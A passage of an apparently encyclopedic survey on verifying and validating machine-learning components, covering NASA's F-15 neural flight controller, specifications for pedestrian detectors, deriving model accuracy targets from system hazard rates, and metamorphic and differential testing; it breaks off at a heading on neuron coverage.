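# Verification and Validation of Machine-Learning Systems

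## What verification, validation and assurance mean for learned software

Engineers verify and validate a system before they let people depend on it. Verification checks that a product meets its stated requirements. Validation checks that it serves its intended use in its real setting. Both concepts were developed for machines and programs whose behaviour somebody had worked out in advance. Machine learning raises the question of how they apply to a learned component, which gets its behaviour from data through a process called training, not from instructions that a programmer wrote. Learned components pick out pedestrians in camera images, for example, and have helped to fly a fighter aircraft with one of its tail surfaces deliberately locked.

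*Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumann, 2002), a NASA report on that aircraft project, defines verification as "build the product right" and validation as "build the right product". In one of its examples, the requirements for a flight-control network restrict altitude to zero and above, and the software enforces that limit exactly. The software passes verification, but it fails validation if the aircraft has to operate in the parts of Death Valley that lie below sea level, because the requirement itself is then wrong.

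In *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, Pullum holds that the high-level definitions of verification and validation stay the same for learned software, but the methods have to change.

### Training, held-out data and other meanings of "validation"

A neural network, the kind of learned component that dominates this literature, is a large formula made of small repeated units. Each unit (a "neuron") multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve *f*:

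$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n)$$

During training, a program feeds the network examples for which the developers know the right output, measures the error, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce it. Low error on these examples is weak evidence that the network will do well on new ones, because a network with enough weights can come close to memorising its training examples. So developers keep some examples out of training and measure the error on this held-out test data afterwards.

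Mackall and colleagues print a small part of the training and test sets for their aircraft network. The network took in quantities such as speed and angle of attack and returned stability coefficients, which describe how the air pushes and turns the aircraft. Another input was sideslip, the angle at which the air meets the aircraft from the side. At one speed and one angle of attack, the training entries include sideslip angles of 2, 5, 7.5 and 10 degrees. The test entries fall in between, at 3.5, 6.25 and 8.75 degrees, so they were not in the training data. However, the expected answer at 3.5 degrees, 0.00065, is the average of the training values at 2 and 5 degrees, 0.000371 and 0.00093, and the next few entries follow the same pattern. Passing the test therefore shows that the network fills the gaps in the table smoothly. More test points from the same table cannot show whether the table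 describes the real aircraft.

Machine-learning developers usually keep back another portion of the data, called the validation set, which they consult repeatedly during training to tune such things as the size of the network or when to stop. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2021), a survey of the field, warns in a footnote that software engineers use "validation" in an essentially different sense, to mean an independent assessment of whether a system satisfies its users' needs. Developers use the validation set to adjust the model, which an independent assessor is not supposed to do.

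In banking, "model validation" means a review of the quantitative models a bank bases its decisions on, whether or not those models learned from data. The current US text is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Fed issued jointly with two other banking regulators to replace guidance from 2011. The consultancy KPMG lists "Model Validation and Monitoring" among its key principles.

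### Hazard and assurance

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm. An aircraft pulling more g than its frame can safely bear is in a hazardous state, whether or not anything breaks. A wrong output from one component is not in itself a hazard. The next correction may cancel it, or it may pass through the rest of the system and lead to a hazardous state. The outcome depends on the whole system, so safety engineers start from hazards and work inwards to components.

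Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence and argument, that a system has a required property such as safety. A team may be right that its network is safe but have no assurance to offer a regulator if it cannot justify that belief. Ashmore and colleagues use the word slightly more narrowly, to mean the evidence that supports a safety argument. Some industries require developers to set out the full argument in an assurance case.

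### Where learning breaks the chain

In conventional safety engineering, engineers analyse a system's hazards and write requirements to avoid them. Designers turn the requirements into a design, programmers turn the design into code, and testers check the code against the requirements. Reviewers can trace each line of code back to a design decision, and from there to a requirement. The standards that Mackall and colleagues apply require this traceability for code.

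If a conventional program is required to treat any rudder deflection above 30 degrees as 30, a reviewer can point to the line of code that makes the comparison and to a test that feeds in 31. (The NASA specification did require such a step, before the data reached the network.) When a network learns how rudder deflection affects the turning of the aircraft, its code consists of multiplications, additions and the curve *f*. This code is the same whether the training went well or badly. Only the weights differ, and no single weight represents a rule about rudders. Code verification still catches programming mistakes in the software that runs the network, but it does not check what the network has learned.

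Testers of ordinary software often measure thoroughness by the share of statements or branches that their tests execute. In the first version of their survey, Ashmore and colleagues (2019) point out that high branch coverage of a neuron's code reveals little, if anything, about the behaviour of the trained network. They also note that the machine-learning workflow has no formal, traceable breakdown of requirements from the system down to its parts. Developers instead specify what they want through the examples in the data. A mislabelled or missing example is in effect a faulty requirement that a conventional requirements review is unlikely to find.

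When a conventional program returns a wrong answer, the code or the requirement contains a mistake that someone can find and fix. A network that approximates a function to within a few per cent is slightly wrong for almost every input and more wrong for some, with no bug to remove. Ashmore and colleagues conclude that it is typically unreasonable to expect such models to be as reliable as traditional components, so the surrounding system must tolerate an occasional incorrect output.

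In *Verification and validation of neural networks*, Taylor, Darrah and Moats (2003) observed that neural networks did not fit the prevailing ways of developing and certifying software. They also thought that ordinary testing, on data similar to the training data, was adequate in most cases. That seems fair, but flight control is an exception.

### The F-15 flight controller

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System was meant to keep damaged aircraft flyable. Mackall and colleagues count at least ten aircraft that had major flight-control failures in the preceding thirty years, killing more than 1,100 people. The test aircraft was an F-15B, heavily modified with canards (small control surfaces ahead of the wings), steerable engine nozzles and digital flight controls.

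The 2002 design combined two kinds of network. A pre-trained network learned the healthy aircraft's stability coefficients from wind-tunnel data, and engineers froze its weights before flight. In the air, a separate program estimated the actual coefficients from sensor readings. If a rudder stuck, those estimates would differ from the pre-trained network's values, and an online-learning network, whose weights kept changing during flight, would learn a correction and pass it to the controller.

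The frozen network can be checked by methods close to conventional ones. Mackall and colleagues begin with the amount of training data. As a rule of thumb, a network with *W* weights and a tolerated error ε needs about *W*/ε examples, so an error of 1% calls for a hundred examples per weight. They look for unexpected jumps between the training points. They also check that inputs on very different scales (0 to 0.5 and 0 to 100,000, say) have not made the computed error disappear through rounding, which would give a false impression of success. They confirm that loading the weights onto a new system has not changed them. The sample specification requires a test on data not used in training, across the entire range of every input, with a maximum error of 15% and an average error below 5%.

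The specification needs both limits. Suppose a network errs by 1% at 990 test points and by 40% at ten others. Its root-mean-square error, a standard way of averaging, comes to about 4.1%, inside the 5% limit, and yet at ten flight conditions the controller is working from badly wrong numbers. Mackall and colleagues attach a warning of this kind to their discussion of training: a low mean squared error does not mean that the network has learned adequately over the whole range. (The maximum has a weakness of its own, because it is only the maximum over the points that somebody tried.)

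Validation then moved through increasingly realistic test set-ups, from a software-only simulation on a workstation, to simulators containing real flight hardware, to the aircraft itself, with a pilot judging how it handled.

The report offers much less on the online-learning network. By its own account, its coverage is not comprehensive, and NASA was still looking for methods. The network keeps learning in flight, so it soon differs slightly from the version tested on the ground. The checks therefore focus on the learning mechanism rather than the learned function. Engineers test each module of the code, compare one version of the network against others, inspect plots of its output, and measure how long it takes to adapt. This network divides its inputs into regions, so they also examine the whole boundary of a region, not just its corners and midpoints.

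The plan also included a stability proof for the learning rule, using a Lyapunov function. This is a quantity, like stored energy, that is zero at the desired resting point, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. If engineers can find such a function, the system must settle towards that point. The proof covers weights that nobody has seen yet, which no test can do. But it holds only under the assumptions of the mathematical model, and it guarantees only that the system will settle eventually, which may be after the airframe is overloaded.

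*Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, describes how NASA dealt with that gap in a later version of the controller. The team wrote its requirements as numbered "shall" statements, ran scripted simulations for each, and had a test conductor and a witness mark every result pass or fail. Although they also had a Lyapunov proof, they planned for the network to go badly wrong. The worst case they considered was a "hardover", a command that drives a control surface rapidly to one side and holds it there. An early monitor switched the network off when acceleration reached 6 g, but in simulation the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. A new monitor, which limited how far a command could run in one direction at high speed, held the excursion to about 2.3 g. After a disengagement, the aircraft reverted to its conventional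 control laws.

In flight, with the left tail surface locked, the recorded behaviour closely matched the simulation, apart from one very small yaw signal. This is evidence that the simulator was accurate. But the case for safety seems to rest mainly on the ordinary code around the network, and much less on what the team had shown about what the network would learn.

Validation was also difficult for a reason that had little to do with learning. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues, working on the same programme, note that general numerical criteria for piloted aircraft are very hard to obtain because the final judgement is a pilot's and is subjective. They contributed a tool that calculates a band of uncertainty around the network's output as the network runs. In simulation, the band widened sharply after a canard failure and narrowed again as the network adapted. A narrow band is a sign that the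 network has settled, but it may have settled on the wrong correction.

### Why good average performance is not a safety argument

In *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* (2003), Kurd and Kelly argued that much of the research had the wrong goal. Many techniques made networks more accurate on unseen data, but in their view none provided an acceptable safety argument, and as a result networks in safety-critical fields had mostly stayed in advisory roles.

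For example, two hypothetical networks that read road signs could each get 100 signs wrong out of 10,000, one by confusing different kinds of parking sign and the other by missing stop signs. Both would be 99% accurate, so a safety engineer could not tell from accuracy alone which one to keep off the road. To assess safety, someone also has to connect the errors to hazards.

Kurd and Kelly proposed four criteria that a network should satisfy before anyone calls it acceptably safe:

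- The function that the network performs matches the target function, or at least a part of it for which engineers can identify and mitigate all the hazards.
- Its observable behaviour is predictable and repeatable. This applies during learning as well: new learning must not spoil an answer that was previously valid.
- It tolerates faults in its inputs, where a fault means an input outside the specified set. (They treat this one as optional, depending on the application.)
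- It does not create hazardous outputs, whatever the condition of its inputs.

They wanted these claims supported by analysis as well as testing. For the first criterion in particular, they argued that probing a network from outside would not be enough, and that engineers would need some account of what its internal parts do. One way to ensure that the second criterion is met is to allow learning during development and forbid it after deployment, but they recognized that this would remove the ability that the F-15 project was trying to exploit.

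The criteria are a good list of what a safety argument has to cover, but they are less help with how to make the argument, which was outside the scope of a short paper. Two of them also rely on specifications that may not exist. The first assumes that somebody can state the target function. Engineers have a table for stability coefficients, but nothing comparable for "pedestrian". The last criterion defines a hazardous output as one outside a specified set or target function, which works poorly if engineers consider outputs one at a time. For example, a large command such as the F-15 hardover may be just what a damaged aircraft needs for a moment, but dangerous if it persists. Engineers can therefore write down the set of hazardous outputs only after they have analysed the aircraft as a whole.

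Kurd and Kelly asked for evidence about the product, meaning how a particular network behaves, whereas conventional software standards often rely on evidence that a team followed the right process. The NASA line of work stayed closer to process. Pullum, Taylor and Darrah's *Guidance for the Verification and Validation of Neural Networks* (2007) gathered more than five years of applied research, prompted by NASA's needs, into a supplement to IEEE 1012-1998, the general standard for software verification and validation. As a supplement, it keeps the existing activities and adds what adaptive systems need. However, a good process is weaker evidence for a trained network than for hand-written code, because the steps a team can inspect do not determine the network's behaviour in the same way.

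### Four stages and the question each must answer

Ashmore and colleagues combine the two approaches. They divide the life of a learned component into four stages, as a process standard would, and then ask what properties the product of each stage must have.

| Stage | What comes out of it | The question it must answer |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | Data sets for training and for verification | Do the data represent the wanted behaviour in the place of use, with adequate coverage, balance and accuracy? |
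| Model learning | A trained model | Does the model perform well, including on inputs unlike its training data, and can people interpret and reuse it? |
| Model verification | Evidence about the model | Does the model meet its requirements on inputs absent from training, and is the evidence understandable and relevant to real conditions? |
| Model deployment | A working system | Is the model fit for this system, can the system cope when the model is wrong, and can engineers update it safely? |

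The 2019 version assigns only one data-stage property, relevance, to validation. A set of German road signs may be accurate, balanced and complete in its own terms but still be wrong for a car in Britain. Validation therefore starts before there is a model. The F-15 engineers also had to decide which data were relevant. Their training data covered upward canard deflections only to 5 degrees, although the hardware allowed 15, because the control schedule never went beyond 5. That was reasonable, but a later change to the schedule could make the data inadequate even if nobody changed the network.

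Coverage also needs care, because a component may receive a wider range of inputs than normal use suggests. Ashmore and colleagues distinguish the effects of the environment, failures elsewhere in the system, and deliberate attacks. For example, a fly on a camera lens is an environmental effect, while a cracked lens is a failure. A data set collected from cars in good repair may include many images taken with a fly on the lens but none taken through a cracked lens.

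Developers tune and compare models during the learning stage, so the performance figures from that stage come from the people with the most interest in good results. Verification tests the model again on separate data, which an independent team can hold. It should also test conditions that matter in the application. For a car, robustness to changes in the weather matters more than robustness to changes in image contrast. When a model fails, the developers go back to the data or the training and try again. If they keep reusing the same verification examples, they will gradually fit the model to those examples too, and the examples will no longer serve as held-out data.

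Deployment requires evidence about the system, not just the model, because the same model can be fit for purpose in one system and unfit in another. The pre-trained F-15 network had learned from data that excluded the landing configuration, so even a perfect score on its own test set would not have justified using it to land.

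## Specifications: what a learned component is checked against

The F-15 engineers could check their pre-trained network against a table of stability coefficients, but nobody has such a table for pedestrians. A specification is a statement of required behaviour precise enough to check against, and it is not obvious what that statement would be for a component that finds people in camera images. This difficulty has led to a sceptical argument:

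1. To verify a component is to check it against a specification.
2. Developers use machine learning for tasks that nobody can specify.
3. Therefore nobody can verify a learned component.

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports an argument from the car industry that perception cannot be fully verified because it cannot be fully specified. This conflicts with ISO 26262, the industry's functional-safety standard, which implicitly assumes that developers specify everything a system does.

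### The argument applied to a pedestrian detector

Verification needs a specification by definition. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, tried to measure how much a team loses without one. They reviewed the verification and testing methods that ISO 26262 recommends for software, giving more weight to those it recommends strongly. If there is no specification but people can read the implementation, about half of the methods still apply (50% for verification, 52% for testing). If there is a specification but the implementation is unreadable, 26% of verification methods and 97% of testing methods still apply. A typical pedestrian detector has both problems, but they give no figure for that case. The percentages are based on counts of recommended methods, which may not track how many faults the methods find.

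Developers sometimes use learning even where someone could write a specification, as with the F-15 network. Salay and Czarnecki compare two requirements for a car, "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" and "detect obstacles within 10 meters". They think engineers could specify the obstacle requirement precisely and program it conventionally, using radar and laser sensors. Since every pedestrian is an obstacle, a car that only has to avoid pedestrians could use the obstacle requirement instead. They propose requiring developers to consider such a replacement before using machine learning. The replacement fails, however, if the car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles and has to identify which one is a person.

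The premise seems right for "pedestrian". *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) cites evidence that rules capture human categories only in part, and that people also need examples. People also don't apply their own categories very consistently. The survey *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) describes an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, their second labels were 81% consistent with their first.

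Salay and colleagues reject the idea that the training set is the specification. A specification covers every input of a given kind, possibly infinitely many, and a training set contains only some of them. Training also pushes the network to agree with those examples, so the agreement is not independent evidence.

If nobody can specify pedestrian detection completely, nobody can verify it completely, but engineers may still be able to specify and check parts of it. Much ordinary software has the same limitation to some degree. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) notes that good formal specifications are hard to write even in fields where formal verification has succeeded.

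### Two different gaps

The claim that "nobody can specify a pedestrian" combines two separate problems. One is the gap between what people want and what they write down. The altitude requirement that ruled out Death Valley had this fault. A written requirement for a pedestrian detector may likewise omit people in wheelchairs, or leave it unclear whether someone pushing a bicycle counts. Closing this gap is part of validation.

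The other gap lies between the written requirement and the numbers that the network receives. A camera image reaches the network as a grid of brightness and colour values, and the word "pedestrian" does not pick out any pattern in that grid. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. They write out a logical formula for a person standing up: an object with two different legs, two different arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected. The formula looks exact, but "leg" and "torso" are no better defined in pixels than "pedestrian" was. A wire-frame model of the body does better, because a program can fit it to an image and a person can still understand it. (Such models are themselves partly trained from examples, so the gap narrows without closing.)

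Mohseni, Yu and colleagues warn in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2022) that a model without a specification may learn something other than what its designers intended. Either gap can cause this, but the remedies differ, and most replies to the sceptic address only one gap.

### Partial specifications

A partial specification is a constraint that every input and output of a component must satisfy, without determining the right output for every input. Salay and Czarnecki's description of a standing person is a sufficient condition, since anything that meets it is very probably a pedestrian. They also give a necessary condition, that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall. In the 2017 paper the limit was 9 feet, and a performer on stilts might exceed either. Developers can use the height rule to clean the training data, guide training, check the finished model, or discard false detections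 while the car is driving.

Other constraints compare the outputs for related inputs. A function *F* is invariant under a change *g* if

$$F(g(I)) = F(I) \quad \text{for every input } I$$

For example, *g* might move the contents of an image one pixel to the right, which should not change the answer to "is there a pedestrian?". If the detector also draws a box around the person, the box should move by one pixel too, a property called equivariance. A similar constraint, monotonicity, limits the direction in which an output can change. For example, an estimate of collision risk should never fall when a pedestrian comes closer and nothing else changes. These constraints are attractive because none of them requires a definition of "pedestrian".

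Necessary conditions are also weak. A detector that always answers "no" satisfies both the invariance condition and the condition that no reported pedestrian is over 8 feet tall. Only a sufficient condition rules it out, and for pedestrians the sufficient conditions have the grounding problem. Invariance can also be too strong. If shifting the image by one pixel never changes the answer, then two thousand such shifts don't either, and the detector must still report a pedestrian who has left the frame. So the rule needs a limit on how far the image may change, and somebody has to justify that limit.

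### Requirements based on human performance

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, take the limit from people. If a change to an image does not affect human decisions, it should not affect the machine's. They measure the change with an existing formula for image quality, Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), which gives 1 when an altered image is as good as the original:

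$$\Delta_v = 1 - \text{VIF}$$

They set the score to zero if the change is invisible or improves the image. Then they look for the largest score *t* at which people still do as well as on the originals, and require the same of the model:

$$\text{accuracy on images with } \Delta_v \le t \;\ge\; \text{accuracy on the originals}$$

A second version of the requirement compares the model's answers before and after the change, so it needs no correct labels.

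To find the limits, Hu and colleagues showed images to about 2,000 people online, for 200 milliseconds each, and asked whether there was a car. They altered the images in eight different ways, including blur, noise and artificial frost. For frost, the limit on accuracy was 0.84. They chose a single yes-or-no task to fit their labelling budget, so covering pedestrians would require a new experiment.

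None of the 13 image classifiers tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. Under added noise, the accuracy of one widely used network, ResNet50, fell by 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.61 points, so the test could not establish whether the network complied. Some other results were clearly worse. On a set of small, blurry images, one network's accuracy fell by 8 points when the contrast changed.

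This approach does a good deal to connect requirements written in words to pixels, because human judgement replaces the missing definition. But the requirement is relative: it compares a model's accuracy on altered images with its accuracy on the originals, so an inaccurate model can pass. In an example from Hu and colleagues, ResNet50 gets one of three original images and two of six brightened ones right, and it passes because its accuracy is one third on both. The limits also depend on the kind of image. The limit for frost, for example, dropped from 0.84 to 0.61 on the low-resolution set. A car maker would therefore have to repeat the experiment for a substantially different camera.

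### Requirements on the data

Salay and Czarnecki recommend that developers write the strongest partial specification they can and cover the rest with requirements on the data. A requirement might be that the test images include people in wheelchairs, people partly hidden by parked cars, and people in rain. Engineers can check a data set against such a list without looking at the model.

However, "complete" and "balanced" mean little without something to compare the data with. Shahbeigi and Hawkins found only one work that tackles this problem, by Barzamini and Rahimi. Their method collects a domain's concepts and their variations, finds the concepts present in the data set, and measures the discrepancy. Even a data set that passes does not determine what the network will do because, as Salay and colleagues point out, training twice on the same data can produce different networks. Meeting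 data requirements is therefore evidence about one of the causes of good behaviour, and someone still has to check the behaviour.

### Specifying the whole system instead

Seshia and colleagues suggest changing the problem. On their view, a formal specification of the perception component may be unnecessary, and engineers should specify the system that contains it. They set out five challenges for formal verification, each with a proposed response:

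| Challenge | The difficulty | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling the environment | Nobody can list everything that matters in rush-hour traffic | Identify the assumptions that the system relies on, monitor them in use, and gather data |
| Formal specification | An object recogniser has no obvious formal definition of success | Specify the behaviour of the whole system, and use numerical as well as yes-or-no properties |
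| Modelling a system that learns | The network is very large and may keep changing | Develop simplified models of it and explanations of its outputs |
| Computational tools | Tests must be realistic, and many questions need a number for an answer | Develop randomised and quantitative formal methods |
| Design that is correct by construction | Theories for combining components do not cover learned ones | Build models from examples under formal constraints, and combine checks at design time with checks in operation |

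Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, writes the resulting task as

$$E, M \models P$$

which means that the environment *E* and the system *M* together satisfy the property *P*. For a car, Seshia and colleagues suggest a minimum distance from any object while the car is moving. If *v* is the car's speed and *d* its distance from the nearest object, then *P* is

$$v(t) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d(t) \ge d_{\min} \quad \text{at every time } t$$

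The word "pedestrian" has gone, and so has any reference to a network.

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates the method. In a simulator, a car had to steer around a broken-down vehicle and some traffic cones while keeping a minimum distance from the cones. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car was to begin changing lanes at 15 metres. The program varied the scene in search of a violation, which did not require defining a traffic cone in pixels. It found that the network missed the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed.

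However, the simulator had to draw the cones, so the difficulty of describing what things look like has moved from *P* to *E*. A result about simulated pedestrians applies to real ones only if the simulated ones are realistic enough. Wing raises the same worry about a model studied on its own, where a description of the data, *D*, replaces *E*. She asks how anyone can trust that description when it may rest on the same assumptions as the model.

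The distance property also covers only part of what people want, since a car that never moves satisfies it. Seshia and colleagues believe that whole systems are easier to specify "in many if not most cases". But one engineer interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) found it hard to write precise specifications for an entire automated-driving system, and described relying on high-level measures of qualities such as safety and traffic comfort.

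### From a hazard rate to a target for the model

Developers must derive a network's performance requirement from the requirement on the whole system, which does not state it. Pai (2025) works through this derivation in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign.

Safety assessors rate the loss or malfunction of this warning as minor because pilots are watching for the signs anyway, and aviation guidance allows a minor failure at most once in 1,000 flight hours. Missed signs are given a share of that allowance, based on an analysis of how the parts of the system can fail. After adjusting for the length of a flight and the number of signs on the way, Pai gets a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, or one missed sign in 5,000.

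The network examines 12 images of each sign, and the software confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. The warning therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If it misses each image with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of failure is

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i} p^i (1-p)^{12-i}$$

This reaches the limit at *p* ≈ 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of what the limit allows. So a network that misses one image in ten would be good enough for a system that may miss only one sign in 5,000. (Showing that a real network achieves such a rate is a separate problem.)

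The calculation is valid only if the images are independent, and Pai acknowledges that consecutive video frames are not. Suppose that low sun makes the network miss all 12 images of one sign in a hundred, and that it misses about 9% of the images of every other sign. The network still misses one image in ten on average, but the system now misses at least one sign in a hundred, which is 50 times the limit.

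Pai defends the independence assumption on the grounds that it serves only to set the requirements, which engineers must then verify on realistic, correlated image sequences. This is fair as long as they also test the original requirement on whole signs. The figure of 0.1 is then a useful design target, but meeting it is not evidence that the system meets its safety objective. The derivation also leaves out false alarms, which Pai says makes the requirements too optimistic.

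### Runs of errors and errors of different severity

Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, define a requirement that limits how long errors can persist. Their example is a system that keeps a car in the middle of its lane on a highway, where the probability that the car leaves the safe area must be below 10⁻⁸ per hour. From this limit they derive a perception requirement that the error in the car's estimated sideways position must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 frames in a row.

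The trouble comes when they turn this into a figure for the model. Allowing for errors that tend to persist from one frame to the next, they calculate that the model may be wrong in at most 2.7% of frames, which means an accuracy of at least 97.3%. They then set the requirement at 88.9%, citing safeguards elsewhere in the system and the results of offline validation, but give no calculation for the difference. Yet they go back to the 2.7% limit to derive the other targets, a recall above 0.910 and a precision above 0.995. (Recall is the share of real lane markings that the model finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real.)

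Neither accuracy figure shows whether the component meets the requirement about runs. At 88.9% accuracy, 1,110 of 10,000 frames are wrong. If they are scattered singly, they may be harmless, because the tracking software can fill in a missing lane marking from earlier frames. But they could also form seven runs of more than 143 frames each, and even the 270 wrong frames at 97.3% accuracy could include one such run.

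Recall can hide differences in severity, just as accuracy did in the road-sign example. Shahbeigi and colleagues contrast a missed pedestrian on the pavement, who may be in no danger from the car, with one in its path. If one in a hundred pedestrians in a test set is in the car's path, a detector with 99% recall could have missed all of them. A better set of targets would separately limit the errors that lead to each hazard, and would limit the number of consecutive errors as well as the overall error rate. Shahbeigi and colleagues partly do this by proposing separate requirements for different parts of the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the system is meant to work.

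Redundancy does not remove the problem. An engineer in the interview study described running several algorithms and sensors in parallel, reasoning that it is "very unlikely that all of them would miss this pedestrian". If three detectors each miss one pedestrian in a hundred and their errors are independent, all three will miss the same person once in a million. This is the same independence assumption as before, applied to detectors instead of frames, and it fails if the detectors share a weakness, such as training data with few people in dark clothing. The true rate could then be far higher.

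### What developers have to work with

Shahbeigi and Hawkins conclude that complete specification of learned components is impractical and that partial specification, backed by monitoring in operation, is the viable way forward. They do not think that anyone has settled how much partial specification is enough. They also found little work that derives safety requirements for learned components systematically from those of the system. Two published frameworks, AMLAS for learned components and SACE for the autonomous systems around them, tell developers to produce such requirements, but neither explains in detail how to write them or judge whether they are adequate. (Hawkins is an author of both, so this is partly self-criticism.)

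The weakest point is traceability, which means being able to follow a requirement from the hazard down to the model. The survey found no concrete solution in the literature, much of which instead uses machine learning to manage requirements. Shahbeigi and Hawkins recommend attaching a written argument to each link, explaining why meeting the lower requirement is enough to meet the higher one. The step from 97.3% to 88.9% in the lane-keeping study, for example, needs such an argument. These arguments will also need regular review because developers retrain their models. One engineer in the interview study warned that something slightly off in a learned component can cause "complete degradation" of the entire system.

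## Testing and the problem of deciding when to stop

A tester checking a requirement such as Pai's, that a network miss at most one image in ten, has to decide whether each output is right and when to stop testing. A test oracle is whatever determines whether the output for a given input is right. It may be a person, a table of known answers or another program. Test adequacy is a measure of whether a set of tests is thorough enough.

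Both are hard to obtain for learned components. People can label photographs, though slowly, but *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) points out that even a security professional has trouble telling whether a program is malicious without running it. The lack of an oracle, known as the oracle problem, is not limited to neural networks. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described a class of programs that people write to find answers nobody knows.

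### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing checks a program's outputs against each other, so it can be used when no oracle is available to supply the correct output. The tester states a relation that must hold between the outputs for an input and a changed version of it, runs the program on both, and flags any violation. For example, doubling every number in a list must double the standard deviation. If the program's outputs break this rule, the program is faulty, and the tester can detect this without knowing the correct standard deviation of either list.

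T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed metamorphic testing in 1998 for software in general. Murphy, Kaiser and colleagues brought it to machine learning in *Properties of Machine Learning Applications for Use in Metamorphic Testing* (2008), which describes six broad classes of change to the data, such as adding a constant, multiplying by a constant or reordering. In *Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing* (2010), Xie, Ho and colleagues wrote 11 relations specifically for classifiers and tried them on Weka, a popular open-source package.

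One of the classifiers they tested, nearest neighbours, gives a new case the commonest label among the training examples closest to it. The program measures closeness by adding up the squared differences between the attributes. Xie and colleagues planted a fault that replaced "add this squared difference to the total" with "set the total to this squared difference", so that only the last attribute counts. Here is how a relation exposes that fault, with made-up data, two attributes and one neighbour:

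| | Attributes in original order | Attributes swapped |
|---|---|---|
| New case | (2, 4) | (4, 2) |
| Example labelled "red" | (1, 9) | (9, 1) |
| Example labelled "blue" | (8, 2) | (2, 8) |
| Faulty distance to red | 25 | 1 |
| Faulty distance to blue | 4 | 36 |
| Faulty program's answer | blue | red |

The order of the columns carries no information, so swapping them should not change the answer. It does, so the program is wrong. (The correct distances are 26 and 40 in either order, which makes the right answer "red", but the tester did not need to know that.)

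Ordinary accuracy checks are bad at catching such faults. On the easiest data set, the faulty program mislabelled 1.55% of cases, against 0.06% for the original, but an error rate of 1.55% would be unlikely to prompt an investigation. With a second classifier, naive Bayes, metamorphic testing caught 20 faulty versions, five of which had exactly the same error rate as the original program.

However, a program can violate a relation without being faulty. If two labels tie, the program has to pick one, and renaming the labels may change its choice. Xie and colleagues therefore separate relations that the algorithm must satisfy, which they use for verification, from relations that users merely expect, which they use for validation. Weka's nearest-neighbour code violated only expected relations, while its naive Bayes code violated necessary ones, partly because it rounded values before using them.

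These relations test the training software, since the tester changes the training data and trains again. To test a finished model, the tester changes only its input and can use the invariance, equivariance and monotonicity constraints on a pedestrian detector as metamorphic relations. *From Principles to Practice* describes a satellite-image model with strong overall accuracy that violated a monotonicity rule about vegetation in 47.2% of 5,000 pairs of inputs. The developers cut the average violation rate across four relations from 24.1% to 3.8%, partly by retraining and partly by forcing the output to obey the vegetation rule. Forcing the output is a sensible repair, but testing that rule no longer provides evidence about what the model has learned.

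Metamorphic testing applies readily to language models because it needs only their outputs. *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models* (2026) uses two kinds of edit. Suppose a problem asks how many pens a shop sells in five days at 12 a day. Adding a sentence that all quantities are exactly as given must leave the answer unchanged at 60, and doubling the daily sales must double it to 120. A model that has memorised "60" passes the first check and fails the second, so a tester who uses only edits that preserve the answer will miss the memorisation. Passing both checks does not establish that an answer is right, since a model that multiplied by six days instead of five would give 72 before the sales are doubled and 144 after, and pass.

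### Differential testing and DeepXplore

Differential testing gives the same input to several programs that do the same job and looks for disagreement. Pei and colleagues applied it to neural networks in DeepXplore, which does not wait for disagreements but searches for them. It starts from an input *x* that all the networks put in the same class *c*, picks one network *j* at random, and changes *x* step by step to increase

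$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

Here *F*ₖ(*x*)[*c*] is the probability that network *k* gives to class *c*. The first two terms lower network *j*'s probability for *c* while keeping the other networks' probabilities high. The last term raises the output of a neuron *n* that no test has yet activated, and λ₁ and λ₂ balance the goals. Because networks are differentiable, the program can calculate which small change to the input raises the total fastest. Constraints keep the changes plausible, for instance by allowing only changes in brightness.

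Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks, three for each of five data sets covering handwritten digits, photographs, driving video, PDF files and Android apps. From 2,000 starting inputs per network, they found between 789 and 2,000 inputs on which the networks disagreed, averaging about one a second on a laptop. One driving network correctly steered left for an image but steered right, into the guardrail, for a slightly darker version.

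A disagreement between networks shows that at least one is wrong but not which one. Pei and colleagues took a majority vote when they needed labels for retraining. A mistake that all the networks share produces no disagreement. The researchers thought such mistakes unlikely because developers mostly build and train their networks independently, but in their own driving experiment all three networks had learned from the same video.

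### Neuron coverage

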